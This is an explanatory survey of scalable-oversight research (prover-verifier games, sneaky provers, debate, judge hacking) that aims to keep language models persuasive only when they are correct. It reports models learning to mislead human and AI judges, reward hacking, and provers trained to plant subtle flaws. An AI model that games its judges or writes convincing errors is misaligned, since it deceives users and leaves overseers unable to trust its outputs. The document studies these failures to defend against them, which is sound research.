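# Training AI systems to be persuasive only when they are correct

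## Correctness, convincingness and checkability

Developers train language models partly by rewarding answers that a judge approves. The judge may be a person or another language model standing in for one. This method works as long as the judge can tell good answers from bad ones. When the judge can't, a wrong answer that sounds right can receive as much reward as a correct one. Researchers have proposed several training objectives to prevent this. Prover-verifier games reward a model for convincing a second, usually smaller model, but only when the answer matches a known correct one. Debate rewards an opponent for finding fault with the answer before the judge decides. Other methods replace the judge with a program and reward only what the program can confirm. Researchers disagree about whether such training makes judges more accurate and answers better, or makes false arguments as convincing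 as true ones.

### Rewarding a language model

All of these methods use reinforcement learning. The model samples several answers to a problem, which differ because a language model picks its words partly at random. A reward function scores each answer, and training then makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. This cycle repeats over thousands of problems. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) sampled four answers to each school maths problem and gave a reward of 1 if the final answer matched the reference and 0 otherwise. Accuracy on problems held back from training rose from 9.6% to 57.0%.

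The reward can also come from an opinion, as in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) had a language model vote eight times on each solution and used the share of favourable votes as the reward, so six favourable votes gave a reward of 0.75. In both cases, the update reinforces whatever the high-scoring answers had in common, which may be a sound derivation or a confident tone.

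### Four cases

An answer is correct or incorrect, and the judge accepts or rejects it. The table gives what three simple rewards pay in each case.

| Answer | Judge's verdict | Reward for correctness | Reward for acceptance | Reward for both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Accepts | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Correct | Rejects | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Incorrect | Accepts | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Incorrect | Rejects | 0 | 0 | 0 |

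All the difficulty comes from the two middle rows, which contain the judge's errors. If the judge never erred, those rows would be empty and the three rewards would be identical.

A model rewarded only for correctness gets full reward for a correct solution even if nobody can follow it. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model this way at OpenAI in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. Its solutions grew longer and, late in training, became largely unintelligible, although its final answers were still correct.

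A reward for acceptance has the opposite fault. It depends only on convincingness, the score or acceptance rate that a judge gives an answer, so an error that gets past the judge receives the same reward as a correct answer. Gaining reward through the judge's mistakes is called judge hacking. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports signs of it after ordinary training on a stand-in for human approval.

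The combined reward for correctness and convincingness is given only in the top row. A model that already has the right answer can still gain by presenting it so that the judge recognises it, which creates pressure towards clear writing. However, a correct answer gets no reward if the judge fails to understand it. In practice, designers use graded scores instead of ones and zeros, and they have to decide how to rank a correct but unconvincing answer against a convincing wrong one.

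### Completeness and soundness

A trustworthy judge has two properties, completeness and soundness. Completeness means that a correct answer can be shown to be correct and that the judge then accepts it, so no cases fall in the second row of the table. Soundness means that the judge rejects an incorrect answer however skilfully someone argues for it, so no cases fall in the third row. Both ideas come from the theory of interactive proofs. *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1989) required that one can prove a true theorem but not a false one, and that checking a proof is efficient however long the proof took to find.

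A small experiment illustrates the two properties. In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained two neural networks on whether an image contained a blue plus sign. One network, the prover, always tried to get the other, the verifier, to answer "yes". The pair learned to use coordinates as proof. The prover sent the position of the plus sign if there was one, and otherwise the position of the most convincing patch it could find. The verifier looked at that position and accepted only if the plus sign was there.

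A judge can easily be complete by accepting everything, or sound by rejecting everything. Soundness is the more demanding property because it covers every argument that anyone might make for an incorrect answer, and one misleading argument that convinces the judge is enough to break it. Completeness needs only one argument that works for each correct answer.

In symbols, let v(x, z) be the judge's score, between 0 and 1, for a solution z to a problem x, and let π(x) be the solution that the prover writes. Kim and Lee define the two conditions as follows:

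- Completeness: for every problem x, if π(x) is correct, then v(x, π(x)) = 1.
- Soundness: for every problem x and every possible solution z′, if z′ is incorrect, then v(x, z′) = 0.

A prover is checkable if some verifier satisfies both conditions. The prover doesn't have to be right about everything. Kirchner and colleagues' definition of completeness did require this, since the helpful prover had to solve every problem and convince the verifier each time. Kim and Lee object that a model may fail on some problems and still give checkable proofs on others, and a sound verifier will reject the failures. Their definition is more useful here because it separates how often a model is right from how easily a verifier can tell.

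No neural network meets either condition perfectly. Kirchner and colleagues settle for a verifier that recognises most of the helpful prover's correct solutions and seldom accepts incorrect ones from adversaries with a limited training budget. They consider only adversaries from the same model family as the helpful prover. A claim of soundness in this field therefore covers only the attacks that researchers have tried, and a new kind of attack can overturn it.

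### The capability gap

The methods discussed here are for judges that often cannot solve the problems themselves, because they have less skill, time or information than the model whose work they assess. A judge that could solve every problem would have little use for arguments, since it could compare the model's answer with its own. In the interactive proofs of Goldwasser and colleagues, the prover has unlimited computing power and the verifier has very little.

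Experimenters reproduce the gap in several ways. Wen and colleagues gave people three minutes to judge an answer about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). In some cases, the verifiers used by Kirchner and colleagues had a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute or less. In the study by Kenton and colleagues, the judge could solve about 66% of the competition-style maths problems unaided, and the model in training started slightly below that level but soon passed it. For some runs, the researchers weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to under fifty words, so that it would have to rely on what the debaters told it.

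That reliance is awkward because whoever writes the argument benefits from a favorable verdict. The hope is that checking is easier than solving. In the plus-sign experiment, for example, the verifier needed to inspect only one patch of the image. But Brown-Cohen and Kenton observe in the blog post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, which shares its title with the paper, that convincing a language-model judge is often easier than solving the task. Both claims can be true, since checking a proof line by line may be easier than finding it, and writing a bad proof that survives a hurried reading may be easier than either.

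The size of the compute gap between prover and verifier also matters. With a verifier at a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, Kirchner and colleagues found that training became unstable and produced weak provers whose work was hard to read. With a verifier as large as the prover, answers were strong but again hard to follow, and the verifier stopped becoming more robust from round to round. They could not rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause, but they also suspected that a very small verifier may be unable to check anything, and that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) warns of a worse outcome in debate, where debaters that become more capable than their judge could invert the training signal, so that it reinforces errors the judge finds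 plausible.

### Where a correctness condition can come from

To reward a system for being persuasive only when its answer is correct, the training process needs a signal of whether the answer is correct. This signal can come from a set of labels, an opponent or a mechanical checker.

A correctness label is a trusted record of whether an answer is right. Prover-verifier games use labels to train the verifier and to decide whether to reward a persuasive solution. Of the three arrangements, only this one makes the reward for persuasion depend directly on correctness. Kenton and colleagues point out in passing that a developer who has labels can reward correctness directly and needs no judge. But Kirchner and colleagues want solutions that people can check, which correctness training did not give them. They also hope that models trained this way will write checkable solutions to problems without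 labels, but they trained on a single dataset and did not test this.

Debate is meant for problems without labels. In the version that Kenton and colleagues trained, the proposer's reward is its share r of the judge's votes and the critic's is 1 − r, so neither reward depends directly on whether the answer is correct. The designers hope that flawed answers are easier to attack than sound ones, so that these rewards have the same effect as labels. Brown-Cohen and Kenton add that, even in theory, the signal is accurate only if both players try as hard as they can to win. Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which one model argues to the judge with no opponent. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) describes consultancy as a worst-case variant of reinforcement learning from human feedback.

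A mechanical checker applies fixed rules, so persuasive wording doesn't affect its result. *Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026) lists theorem provers, game engines and code execution among its examples. Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can verify, either accepts a proof or returns an error. When such a program supplies the reward, a model earns it by passing the check. Some checkers still depend on labels, since a program that matches final answers needs a reference answer, while a proof checker needs only the theorem and the proof. Work can also pass a check without being what people want. Brown-Cohen and Kenton give the example of code that passes its tests but is hard to maintain.

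### Measures of success

Reward is the easiest number to report but the least informative, because it rises both when training succeeds and when the model learns to exploit flaws in the judge. Studies therefore set aside some labels for evaluation, even if they use none in training, and report one or more of four other quantities.

Answer accuracy is how often the model's own answer is correct, whatever the judge thinks of it. In maths experiments, usually only the final answer is scored, so a correct answer reached through faulty reasoning counts as a success. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their own measure has this limitation.

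Judge accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the truth, and it depends on the mix of answers. If nine answers in ten are correct, a judge that accepts everything is 90% accurate. Kenton and colleagues instead use the Matthews correlation coefficient, which draws on all four cells of the table and is 1 for perfect verdicts and about 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth. They define reward hacking as a fall in this coefficient during training. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) uses macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on correct and incorrect answers.

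Another measure is how often the judge accepts false answers from a model whose task is to deceive. This tests soundness under attack, and a judge that catches ordinary mistakes may still fail it. Wen and colleagues instead measured how often people accepted the mistakes of a model that nobody had told to mislead them. They calculated this rate only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so that a change in which questions it failed could not distort the comparison.

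Lastly, the accuracy of human readers needs its own experiment, because a person may still be unable to follow a solution that a small verifier can assess. Kirchner and colleagues gave contractors 45 seconds per solution and recorded how often they judged it correctly and how long they took. The contractors had to judge the solution itself, not just its final answer, which is a stricter standard of correctness than the one used for answer accuracy.

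These quantities can move in opposite directions. Suppose a model answers the same 100 problems before and after training, and the same judge rules on every answer.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 60 | 70 |
| Correct answers that the judge accepts | 54 | 68 |
| Incorrect answers that the judge accepts | 8 of 40 | 24 of 30 |
| Answer accuracy | 60% | 70% |
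| Judge accuracy | 86% | 74% |
| Matthews correlation | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| Share of accepted answers that are wrong | 13% | 26% |

The model has become better at the task, but the judge has become worse at assessing its answers. Acceptance, which served as the reward, has risen from 62 answers to 92. Someone who uses every answer without consulting the judge is better off than before, but for someone who uses only the answers the judge accepts, the error rate has risen from about one in eight to one in four.

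Whether correctness or checkability matters more depends on what a developer plans to deploy. Brown-Cohen and Kenton keep only the proposer's first answer and discard the rest of the debate, so they prioritize the accuracy of that answer and accept that the critic may lie during training. Kirchner and colleagues want solutions that a person can check, so a gain in accuracy does not make up for readers no longer being able to spot the errors.

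## The case for rewarding persuasion against known answers

Some tasks, such as school mathematics, have known answers, but many that developers care about do not. Kirchner and colleagues propose using problems with known answers to teach a model to argue in a way that works only for correct answers. The model practises writing both correct and incorrect solutions convincingly, so that the verifier can learn to reject the incorrect ones. If the method works, a solution that passes the verifier is probably right, and a weaker reader can see why.

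The solutions are meant for people, but the researchers trained against small language models. Such models already help to judge other models' work and are easier to use in large numbers than human judges. They also come in many sizes, so researchers can vary the gap in ability between the model writing solutions and the model judging them. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), OpenAI's announcement of the work, reports that the training also made the text easier for people to evaluate.

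### The original game

Anil and colleagues designed the game for yes-or-no questions. The verifier's loss is low when it gives the right answer, while the prover's loss is low when the verifier says "yes", whatever the truth. Let x be the problem, z the prover's message, y the true answer (1 for yes, 0 for no) and p(y | x, z) the probability that the verifier gives to y. Training lowers these two losses:

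- Verifier: −log p(y | x, z)
- Prover: −log p(1 | x, z)

The players' interests coincide when the true answer is "yes" and conflict when it is "no".

Whether the prover sends useful evidence depends on which player commits to a strategy first. If the prover commits first, the verifier can learn to decode any pattern in the messages, including patterns that reveal which claims are false, so the prover does best by sending messages that carry no information. Anil and colleagues call this failure "flood-the-zone". If the verifier commits first, the prover faces a fixed standard of evidence. When that standard is sound, the prover can meet it only for true claims, and it gains by sending real evidence for them.

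Game theorists call the stable outcome of such a game a Stackelberg equilibrium. The leader chooses its strategy expecting the follower to make its best response. Anil and colleagues proved that if the verifier leads and commits to its strategy before seeing the problem, the equilibria are exactly the complete and sound protocols. The timing matters because a verifier that already knew the problem could commit to the right answer and ignore the prover.

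When both players choose at the same time, every complete and sound protocol is still stable, but so are some useless arrangements. For example, if the verifier ignores all messages, the prover has no reason to send informative ones. Anil and colleagues used this version in their experiments anyway, because working out how the prover would respond to each change in the verifier takes a lot of computation.

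### Two roles and two conditions

Kirchner and colleagues adapted the game to problems with many possible answers. Their verifier scores a written solution, and their prover plays two roles: the helpful prover writes h(x) and the sneaky prover writes s(x). Let c(x, z) be 1 if the final answer in solution z matches the reference and 0 otherwise. The verifier's loss averages its errors over both roles:

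L = ½ E[ℓ(v(x, h(x)), c(x, h(x)))] + ½ E[ℓ(v(x, s(x)), c(x, s(x)))]

Here E is the average over problems, and ℓ is zero only when the verifier's score v equals c. The prover's reward has the same structure:

R = ½ E[r(v(x, h(x)), c(x, h(x)))] + ½ E[r(v(x, s(x)), 1 − c(x, s(x)))]

The second input to r, written q, is 1 if the solution fits the role, meaning that it is correct from the helpful prover or incorrect from the sneaky one. The function r has to meet two conditions:

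- **Role first:** r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 0) for any scores v₁ and v₂. Any solution that fits the role earns more than any solution that does not.
- **Then convincingness:** if v₁ > v₂, then r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 1). Among solutions that fit the role, the more convincing one earns more.

For the helpful prover, a correct solution that fails to convince therefore ranks above a convincing error.

Kirchner and colleagues proved that under these conditions a verifier-leading Stackelberg equilibrium is equivalent to completeness and soundness. The main step of the proof starts from the fact that, at equilibrium, the verifier makes no mistakes on the solutions that the helpful and sneaky provers write. If some other incorrect solution had a score above zero, the sneaky prover could earn more by switching to it, so the players would not have been at equilibrium. Similarly, a helpful prover that gave a wrong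 answer could earn more by switching to a correct one.

The theorem depends on strong assumptions. The prover can be any fixed mapping from problems to solutions, whereas a real language model is limited and partly random. Each problem must have at least one correct and one incorrect solution. The proof also requires that a perfect verifier exist. Kirchner and colleagues leave this assumption implicit, while Kim and Lee state it in their version.

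This last assumption limits what the theorem implies about legibility. Since c depends only on the final answer, a verifier with access to every correct answer would be perfect even if it ignored the reasoning, and would accept a correct answer followed by gibberish. Any pressure towards readable arguments has to come from outside the theorem, from the small verifier's inability to solve the problems without the solution's help. Kirchner and colleagues also acknowledge that neural networks are not guaranteed to find an equilibrium efficiently.

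### The training loop

The experiment used a set of grade-school maths problems, to which the researchers added 100,000 synthetic ones generated with ChatGPT. They split the problems into two halves, one for the verifier and one for the prover, so that the two models never trained on the same problem. Both came from the GPT-4 family and had some light training on mathematical writing. Each round then went as follows:

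1. **Collect solutions.** The researchers sampled solutions to the verifier's problems, with equal numbers of correct and incorrect ones. In the opening round these came from the untrained prover. Later rounds mixed in solutions from the provers of all earlier rounds, but kept the total per problem constant.
2. **Train a new verifier.** It started from the same initial weights each time and learned to score correct solutions above incorrect ones for the same problem.
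3. **Train a new prover against that verifier.** The verifier stayed fixed while the prover, also restarted from its initial weights, learned by reinforcement learning on the other half of the problems. For each problem, a random draw assigned the helpful or the sneaky role.
4. **Stop and repeat.** In the main runs, a round ended when the sneaky prover's incorrect solutions scored as high as the helpful prover's correct ones. Its solutions then joined the mixture for the next verifier.

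In step 2, the verifier gives each solution a score V(x, z), which can be any number, positive or negative. For a correct solution z₊ and an incorrect solution z₋ to the same problem, the loss is

−log σ(V(x, z₊) − V(x, z₋)) + λV(x, z)²

where σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the correct solution's lead grows. The λ term keeps scores near zero, because adding the same constant to every score for a problem would otherwise make no difference.

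The verifier leads in this loop because the prover trains against a fixed verifier. Only the mixture of solutions changes from round to round, so any gain in the verifier's robustness must come from those solutions. Kim and Lee kept this structure but weighted each round twice as heavily as the one before, so that their verifier trained more on the latest attacks.

A single model plays both the helpful and the sneaky prover, and only its instructions differ. The sneaky prover's instructions are to include a subtle flaw that changes the answer, supposedly as a study aid, and not to point it out. The helpful prover's accuracy fell towards the end of each round, and Kirchner and colleagues suspect that training the same weights for the sneaky role interfered with it.

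### Three rewards and a worked example

The two conditions allow many reward functions. Kirchner and colleagues tried two designs that combine correctness with the verifier's score V, and a third that uses the score alone:

- **Signed relative convincingness:** subtract the average score of the batch of solutions sampled for the same problem and role, which gives V′. If V′ is above zero, the reward is V′ for a solution that fits the role and −V′ for one that does not. If V′ is zero or below, the reward is −1 regardless of correctness.
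- **Correctness-gated convincingness:** the reward is V if the solution fits the role. Otherwise it is a constant penalty, set at −2 in the experiments, which in practice was below all the verifier's scores.
- **Convincingness alone:** the reward is V, with no roles and no reference to the correct answer.

Suppose the prover samples four solutions to one problem. Their average score is zero, so V′ equals V. The table gives every reward.

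| Solution | Score | Signed, helpful | Signed, sneaky | Gated, helpful | Gated, sneaky | Convincingness alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | −2 | +0.5 |
| B: incorrect | +1.5 | −1.5 | +1.5 | −2 | +1.5 | +1.5 |
| C: correct | −0.5 | −1 | −1 | −0.5 | −2 | −0.5 |
| D: incorrect | −1.5 | −1 | −1 | −2 | −1.5 | −1.5 |

If the reward depends only on convincingness, the incorrect solution B earns the most, so training would reinforce the error that fooled the verifier. Under either of the other two rewards, A is the best choice for the helpful prover and B is the best choice for the sneaky one.

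The gated reward meets both conditions. In the helpful role, the correct solutions A and C rank above B and D, and A ranks above C because it is more convincing. In the sneaky role, B and D rank above A and C.

The signed reward breaks the role-first condition. For the helpful prover, C and D both earn −1, although only C is correct. For the sneaky prover, the order is reversed, with A earning −0.5 and D earning −1 even though only D fits the role. The order can also be reversed for the helpful prover, since an incorrect solution with a relative score of +0.3 would earn −0.3, more than the correct but unconvincing C. The flat penalty also breaks the convincingness condition, because two correct solutions with below-average scores both earn −1 even if one is much more convincing.

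Kirchner and colleagues chose this departure to put convincingness ahead of role for below-average solutions. They found that it improved legibility more than their other rewards did. The theorem therefore does not apply to the reward they used for their main results.

### Why the gated reward trained worse

If the reward works, the sneaky prover should need more training each round to find errors that fool the new verifier. Under the gated reward, the number of training steps it needed fell between rounds 1 and 3 and did not begin to rise until round 5.

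Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the helpful and sneaky roles came to write in different styles. Most helpful solutions in the verifier's training data are correct and most sneaky ones are incorrect. If the styles are recognisably different, the verifier can score well by identifying which role wrote a solution, without learning to check the mathematics.

To test for this, they trained a very small model to predict which role had written a solution. They measured its success by the area under the ROC curve, which is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for random guessing. Under the signed reward, the area came close to 1 by the end of the first round but stayed near 0.5 throughout the last round. Under the gated reward, the roles remained easy to tell apart throughout training.

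The worked example suggests how this could happen. The gated reward gives the sneaky prover −1.5 for D and −2 for A, so it gains by being wrong even when its solution is crude and unconvincing. Under the signed reward, moving from A to D would lower its reward from −0.5 to −1, so an incorrect solution has to be convincing to be worth writing. This may keep the sneaky prover close to the helpful prover's style. The training curves fit this account, since under the gated reward the sneaky prover's accuracy dropped quickly while its convincingness rose more slowly.

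Separation and poor training occurred together, but the evidence does not establish that one caused the other. Kirchner and colleagues tuned the mixture of past solutions for the signed reward and reused it for the gated one. They say better settings or more rounds might have helped, and they ran no human evaluation of the gated version.

### Why train a sneaky prover at all

Teaching a model to write misleading solutions is meant to make it trustworthy by giving the verifier errors to learn from. If every solution came from a helpful prover that was always correct, a verifier that accepted everything would have a loss of zero, but it would be useless once a solution contained an error. A good helpful prover makes few mistakes, and those may not resemble the errors that a deceiver would find.

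Anil and colleagues demonstrated the problem in two small experiments. One was the search for a blue plus sign. In the other, the prover saw a 0 or a 1 and sent one of sixteen symbols, one of which it could send only when it saw a 1. They trained some verifiers against a prover that always argued for "yes" and others alongside a fully cooperative prover. Then they froze each verifier and attacked it, either by training the prover further or by directly adjusting the messages to be as convincing as possible.

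Both kinds of verifier still accepted every true claim. The verifiers from the adversarial game rejected 99% to 100% of false claims, while the cooperatively trained ones rejected none. (The paper mostly calls this measure precision, but the captions of its results tables call it specificity, which is the share of false claims rejected. Specificity is the right term, because precision can't be zero for a verifier that accepts every true claim.) During cooperative training, the verifier had learned to accept the prover's signals without checking what they proved.

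Misleading examples can also come from sources other than a separate sneaky role. When Kirchner and colleagues rewarded convincingness alone, they trained the prover until fewer than 20% of its answers were correct, then used its output to train the next verifier. Later verifiers generally took longer to exploit in the same way, but they did not always resist the other two rewards any better. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) describes a system in which one model searches for evidence, another writes answers, and added noise takes the place of a trained adversary. Noise is easier to produce, but unlike a trained adversary, it does not adapt to the current verifier's weaknesses.

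The adaptive version also leaves the developer with a model that has practised deception. In *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024), Hammond and Adam-Day caution that training a strong prover to mislead a weaker verifier could produce systems that manipulate people.

### The limits of a single message

Hammond and Adam-Day also question how much the game can achieve in theory. In the version that Anil and colleagues analysed, the prover sends one message and the verifier decides without asking any questions. The equivalence between equilibria and sound protocols holds only if the verifier never accepts a false claim, and Kirchner and colleagues' theorem has the same requirement.

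The theory of interactive proofs allows more error. A protocol may reject some true claims and accept some false ones, provided that the highest error rate on any true claim and the highest on any false claim add up to less than 1. This tolerance gives interaction much of its power, because it lets the verifier rely on random questions that a dishonest prover will sometimes answer correctly by luck. If the verifier may never accept a false claim, interaction adds nothing, and the verifier can handle only problems in the class NP, whose "yes" answers have a short proof that a fast program can check.

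Hammond and Adam-Day argue that once the verifier may act randomly, an equilibrium of the single-message game is neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid protocol. In their example, the prover claims that a number from 0 to 3 is odd. One valid protocol always accepts odd numbers and accepts even numbers with a probability of at most 5/8. It is not an equilibrium, because the prover can switch to messages that raise the chance of acceptance for the number 2 from 3/8 to 5/8. An equilibrium can also fail to be a valid protocol, they explain, because the losses are averages. A verifier that is right on 99 common problems and always fooled on one rare problem is 99% accurate, but it has no soundness on the rare one.

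Their alternative, which they call nip, lets the verifier exchange several messages with the prover and judges both players on the worst case:

- Verifier's loss: worst error rate on true claims + worst error rate on false claims
- Prover's loss: worst error rate on true claims − worst error rate on false claims

They prove that the valid protocols are exactly the approximate verifier-leading equilibria of this game. They also compare it with other designs, including mnip, a two-prover version in which the verifier can cross-examine provers that cannot communicate with each other.

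| Protocol | Provers | Exchange | Problems covered in theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-message game | 1 | One message | NP |
| Merlin-Arthur classifier | 2, one helpful and one not | One message | MA (NP with a randomised checker) |
| Debate | 2, opposed | Several rounds | PSPACE (solvable with limited memory, however long it takes) |
| nip | 1 | Several rounds | PSPACE |
| mnip | 2, kept apart | Several rounds | NEXP (proofs may be exponentially long) |

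Other variants add a zero-knowledge condition, under which the verifier learns nothing beyond the answer. This could make it harder to copy a model by questioning it.

These classes describe idealised provers with unlimited computing power, so Hammond and Adam-Day also tested trained models. In their larger experiment, GPT-4o was the prover and the smaller GPT-4o-mini was the verifier, which had to decide whether a Python program met its specification. Half the programs contained a subtle bug, typically a change of about seven characters. All the protocols did modestly better than a verifier trained alone, and nip and mnip did best, with gains of around 11%.

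Part of that advantage may reflect a weak baseline. The training method kept only examples in which the verifier had guessed correctly, so a verifier that already seldom accepted came to accept even less often. When the researchers replaced some guesses with the true labels, the verifier trained alone became much more accurate, while the average accuracy of the interactive protocols changed little. The worst-case results improved for every protocol.

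For school maths, a single message is probably enough, since a full solution fits on a page. The restriction to one message matters more for something like a large program, where a reader would want to ask about particular parts. Kirchner and colleagues suggest adding more rounds.

### Why not reward correctness alone?

One objection is that a developer with an answer key can reward correct answers alone. This is simpler, needs no sneaky prover and avoids the legibility tax, the loss of answer accuracy that Kirchner and colleagues observed when they trained for both correctness and legibility. The objection is sound if only the final answers matter and the new problems resemble the training problems.

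No answer key is available when a model is given a new problem, and even an accurate model will sometimes be wrong. A user then needs either a readable solution or a reliable verifier, and the prover-verifier game is meant to produce both. Kim and Lee show that a developer can train for both correctness and checkability. They reward one model for correctness alone, then train a second, the translator, to rewrite its solutions in checkable form without changing the answers.

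The more ambitious reply is the hope that the training will transfer to problems without labels. Kirchner and colleagues expect that training on a diverse set of subjects could achieve this, but they could not test it with their single dataset of fairly easy, standardised problems. They also note that some judgments, such as recognising a face, are hard to justify in words.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested this directly. Kim and Lee again used only school maths, with no human readers. There is indirect evidence on whether a verifier's judgment transfers and, separately, on whether a model's clearer writing does.

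The evidence for verifiers is mixed. *ProofVerifier* (2026) trained models to assess mathematical proofs written in ordinary language, and they still outperformed their untrained versions on two outside collections of proofs. A rival verifier, built from the same base model and trained on about 3,000 human-labelled proofs from one of those collections, did better on that collection but worse on average across the two. This suggests that even within mathematics, a verifier can fit too closely to the source of its training data.

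*When Good Verifiers Go Bad* (2026) reports a clearer failure with models that answer questions about images. On a mathematical benchmark, training on a verifier's preferences raised accuracy on held-out questions from 65% to 73%. On a different benchmark, with the same model and verifier, accuracy rose by 3.8 points on the training questions but fell by 0.8 points on new ones. A developer who checked only the training questions would have missed the drop. The study shows that gains from verifier-guided training can fail to transfer to new questions, but it did not train its verifier against a sneaky prover, so the result may not apply to adversarially trained verifiers.

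*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) offers some encouragement on the writing side. The researchers first trained a model to shorten its written reasoning, which made the reasoning harder to follow. They then rewarded reasoning that made the model's own output more predictable than other reasoning sampled for the same question did. This reward used no correctness labels or verifier. To measure how much of the lost quality returned, they had a language model rate the reasoning from 0 to 4 for completeness and clarity.

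Training used only GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. In one set of runs, it recovered 56.3% of the loss on GPQA, 42.4% on the broader exam questions of MMLU-Pro and 23.6% on the competition maths of AIME. The absolute changes were small because the losses had been small. On AIME, the average rating had fallen from 3.869 to 3.628, so training recovered about 0.06 points. The result suggests that clearer reasoning can carry over to other subjects, but clear reasoning may still support a wrong answer. Anwar and colleagues also report that earlier attempts to reward a monitor's accuracy directly, which is closer to the prover-verifier approach, produced only limited and inconsistent gains.

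A direct test would train a prover and verifier on maths, move them to law or programming, and use the new subject's labels only for scoring. It would also need a fresh sneaky prover in that subject to test the verifier's soundness. Even a good result would not show that the method works on tasks for which nobody has reliable labels. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that debate and related oversight methods may not work on loosely defined research tasks where people struggle to judge the results.

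## The case for making an opponent expose errors

Debate uses an opponent instead of an answer key to expose errors. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two copies of a model to argue against each other in front of a human judge. Each copy is rewarded when the judge declares it the winner, so if one gives a false answer, its equally able opponent gains by showing why that answer is false. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie in this game.

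Irving and colleagues designed debate as a training method. The judge's verdict is the only reward signal, so training requires no record of the correct answer. Because human time is expensive, the researchers expected a second model, trained to predict human verdicts, to judge most of the debates. After training, a developer can use the model's opening answer without running a debate.

### The game

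Both models see a question and each states an answer, which may be the same as the other's. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and the judge picks the model that made the most useful true statement. The game is zero-sum, meaning one model gains what the other loses.

Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with the question of where to go on vacation. One model says Alaska and the other says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange ends when one model no longer expects to change the judge's mind. If the first model switched to Hawaii halfway through, it would lose, because it would have given up on Alaska. The judge hears only one line of argument, not everything about both places, but if both models chose their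 best moves, that line is evidence about all the arguments they left out.

The example of counting primes shows how a short debate can settle a very large question. Suppose the proposer says there are 78,500 primes below one million, when the true number is 78,498. The proposer must also give a count for each half of the range, say 41,538 and 36,962. The judge only has to check that the two counts add up to the total. The critic points to the upper half, where the count is too high by two, and the proposer must then split that half in the same way. After about twenty rounds, the proposer and critic disagree about a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime.

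Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge, a neural network, saw only six pixels of each image and named the right digit 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. In the debate version, an honest player and a liar took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. The honest player won 88.9% of games when the liar had to name its false digit in advance, but 74.4% when the liar could switch digits during the game. The players were search programs with full access to the judge. They could select pixels misleadingly but could not falsify them. The result is therefore weak evidence about debates in words, where a player can make things up.

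### Four premises

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, suggest measuring a debate design by the accuracy of the most persuasive answer. For that answer to be accurate, four things have to hold:

1. Every false case contains a flaw that someone could point to.
2. The opponent can find the flaw.
3. The judge recognises the flaw once the opponent has shown it.
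4. Training brings both players close to their best possible play.

Irving and colleagues themselves raised most of the objections, and each objection attacks a different part of this chain.

Some false arguments may have no single flaw. In a simulation that includes random events, a dishonest model could pick events that are each plausible but together lead to an extremely unlikely outcome, and a critic would find nothing wrong with any one step. Arguments that combine many pieces of weak evidence are similarly hard to check, because a debate follows only one line of reasoning. Irving and colleagues suggest that one player summarise the evidence and the other challenge any part of the summary. They expect this to work when the pieces combine in a simple way, such as by addition, but are unsure about more complex combinations.

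The opponent may miss a real flaw. A much stronger proposer could tell lies that its critic can't refute, which is why Irving and colleagues use two copies of the same model. But equal strength doesn't help if the flaw is too hard for either copy to find. This is the obfuscated arguments problem, and most of the later theory is an attempt to solve it.

The judge may also fail to recognise an exposed flaw. People tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe, and a debate about advanced mathematics may depend on a step full of terms the judge doesn't know. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) raises this objection using data from human judges. Judges who relied on physical evidence tended to be more accurate, but the samples were small. The worry that training a model to be convincing is dangerous in itself also depends on judges missing exposed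 errors, because if they reliably recognised them, a more convincing debater would just be a better one. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both players for honesty instead, but without a definition of honesty the two could collude on a consistent set of lies.

The last premise concerns training. Irving and colleagues describe a cycle in which both players learn to be honest, forget how to catch lies because they no longer see any, and become vulnerable to an opponent that starts lying again. Training against a pool of earlier opponents sometimes prevents such cycles, but Irving and colleagues knew of no theory that guarantees stable convergence. It is also uncertain whether nearly optimal play is nearly honest.

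### The reward in proposer-critic form

In the version that Kenton and colleagues trained, the proposer earns its share r of the judge's votes and the critic earns 1 − r. Irving and colleagues had suggested an equivalent scheme in which the judge gives one player a score a between −1 and 1 and the other player −a; setting a = 2r − 1 converts one into the other. A player that can only win or lose has reason to gamble when it is behind, either by searching for a subtle argument or by misleading the judge. Irving and colleagues thought that graded scores might discourage such gambles but would make the judge's task harder.

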